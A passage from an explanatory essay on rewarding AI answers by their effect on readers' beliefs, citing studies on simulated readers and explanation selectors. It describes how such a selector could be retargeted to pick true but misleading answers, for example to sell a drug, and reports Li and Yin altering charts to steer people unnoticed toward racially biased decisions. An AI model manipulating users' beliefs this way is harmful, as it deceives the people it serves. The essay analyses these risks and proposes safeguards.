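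Data from real readers can reduce the problem. Shu and colleagues trained a predictor on human decisions. It identified the more helpful of two hints 64.1% of the time, and 72.4% when people's accuracy differed by at least 25 percentage points. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), explanations designed for a neural-network listener also helped people identify birds, although the study covered only five species. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) uses more than 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren to study simulated readers with limited working memory. Data like this could show which groups of readers a simulator represents badly.

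### Questions without an answer key

A list of right answers can't settle whether governments should cancel student debt. A belief score could still measure whether readers know related facts, such as what cancellation would cost and who would benefit, or whether they can state the main arguments on each side. But a slanted answer could teach readers every tested fact and still push them towards one conclusion. The developer would have to pick a side to score the conclusion itself.

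Uncertain facts are easier to handle. If the best evidence puts the chance of a recession at 60%, the system can score a reader's forecast p as (p − 0.6)² without waiting for the outcome. The score is valid only if 60% is a fair reading of the evidence, and experts may disagree about that.

### The same model can mislead

Like an approval score, a belief score rewards a response for its effect on the user's mind. The displacement argument is weaker here because the system is rewarded for making the user's beliefs more accurate. But this applies only to the beliefs being scored, and only if they are scored against the truth.

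The target is easy to change. To select for accuracy, the system picks the candidate that brings the reader's belief in a true statement closest to 1. A company that wanted to sell the drug could change the 1 to a 0. Of the original candidates that pass the check for false statements, B would then score 0.01 and C 0.90, so the system would return B.

Researchers have built selectors with other targets. In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) predict how combinations of explanations will affect a user's decision and show the combination expected to bring that decision closest to the AI's suggestion. Whether this helps or harms the user depends on whether the AI is right.

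In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained models on how people responded to AI recommendations and to charts of the factors behind them, in tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They then used these models to alter the charts and steer people's decisions. People decided better in most tasks when the charts were altered to help them. Their decisions became less fair when the charts were altered to steer them toward a harmful pattern, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. People generally noticed nothing odd about the altered charts.

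Those charts had to support the AI's overall recommendation but did not have to be accurate, so a strict check for false statements would have blocked many of them. That check would not block B, however, and a selector that accurately predicted what its readers would believe could choose whichever true answer misled them most.

Detailed knowledge of individual users makes this dilemma harder. An assistant can't reliably avoid misleading a user without knowing what they already believe, but it could use the same knowledge to work out which users would never notice being misled. A developer can limit the risk by testing answers on a general panel of readers instead of a profile of each user, and by letting outsiders inspect the questions and the target. Soós and colleagues used their simulated readers only during development, which keeps them out of the assistant that people use but would not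 stop a developer from changing the target before release.
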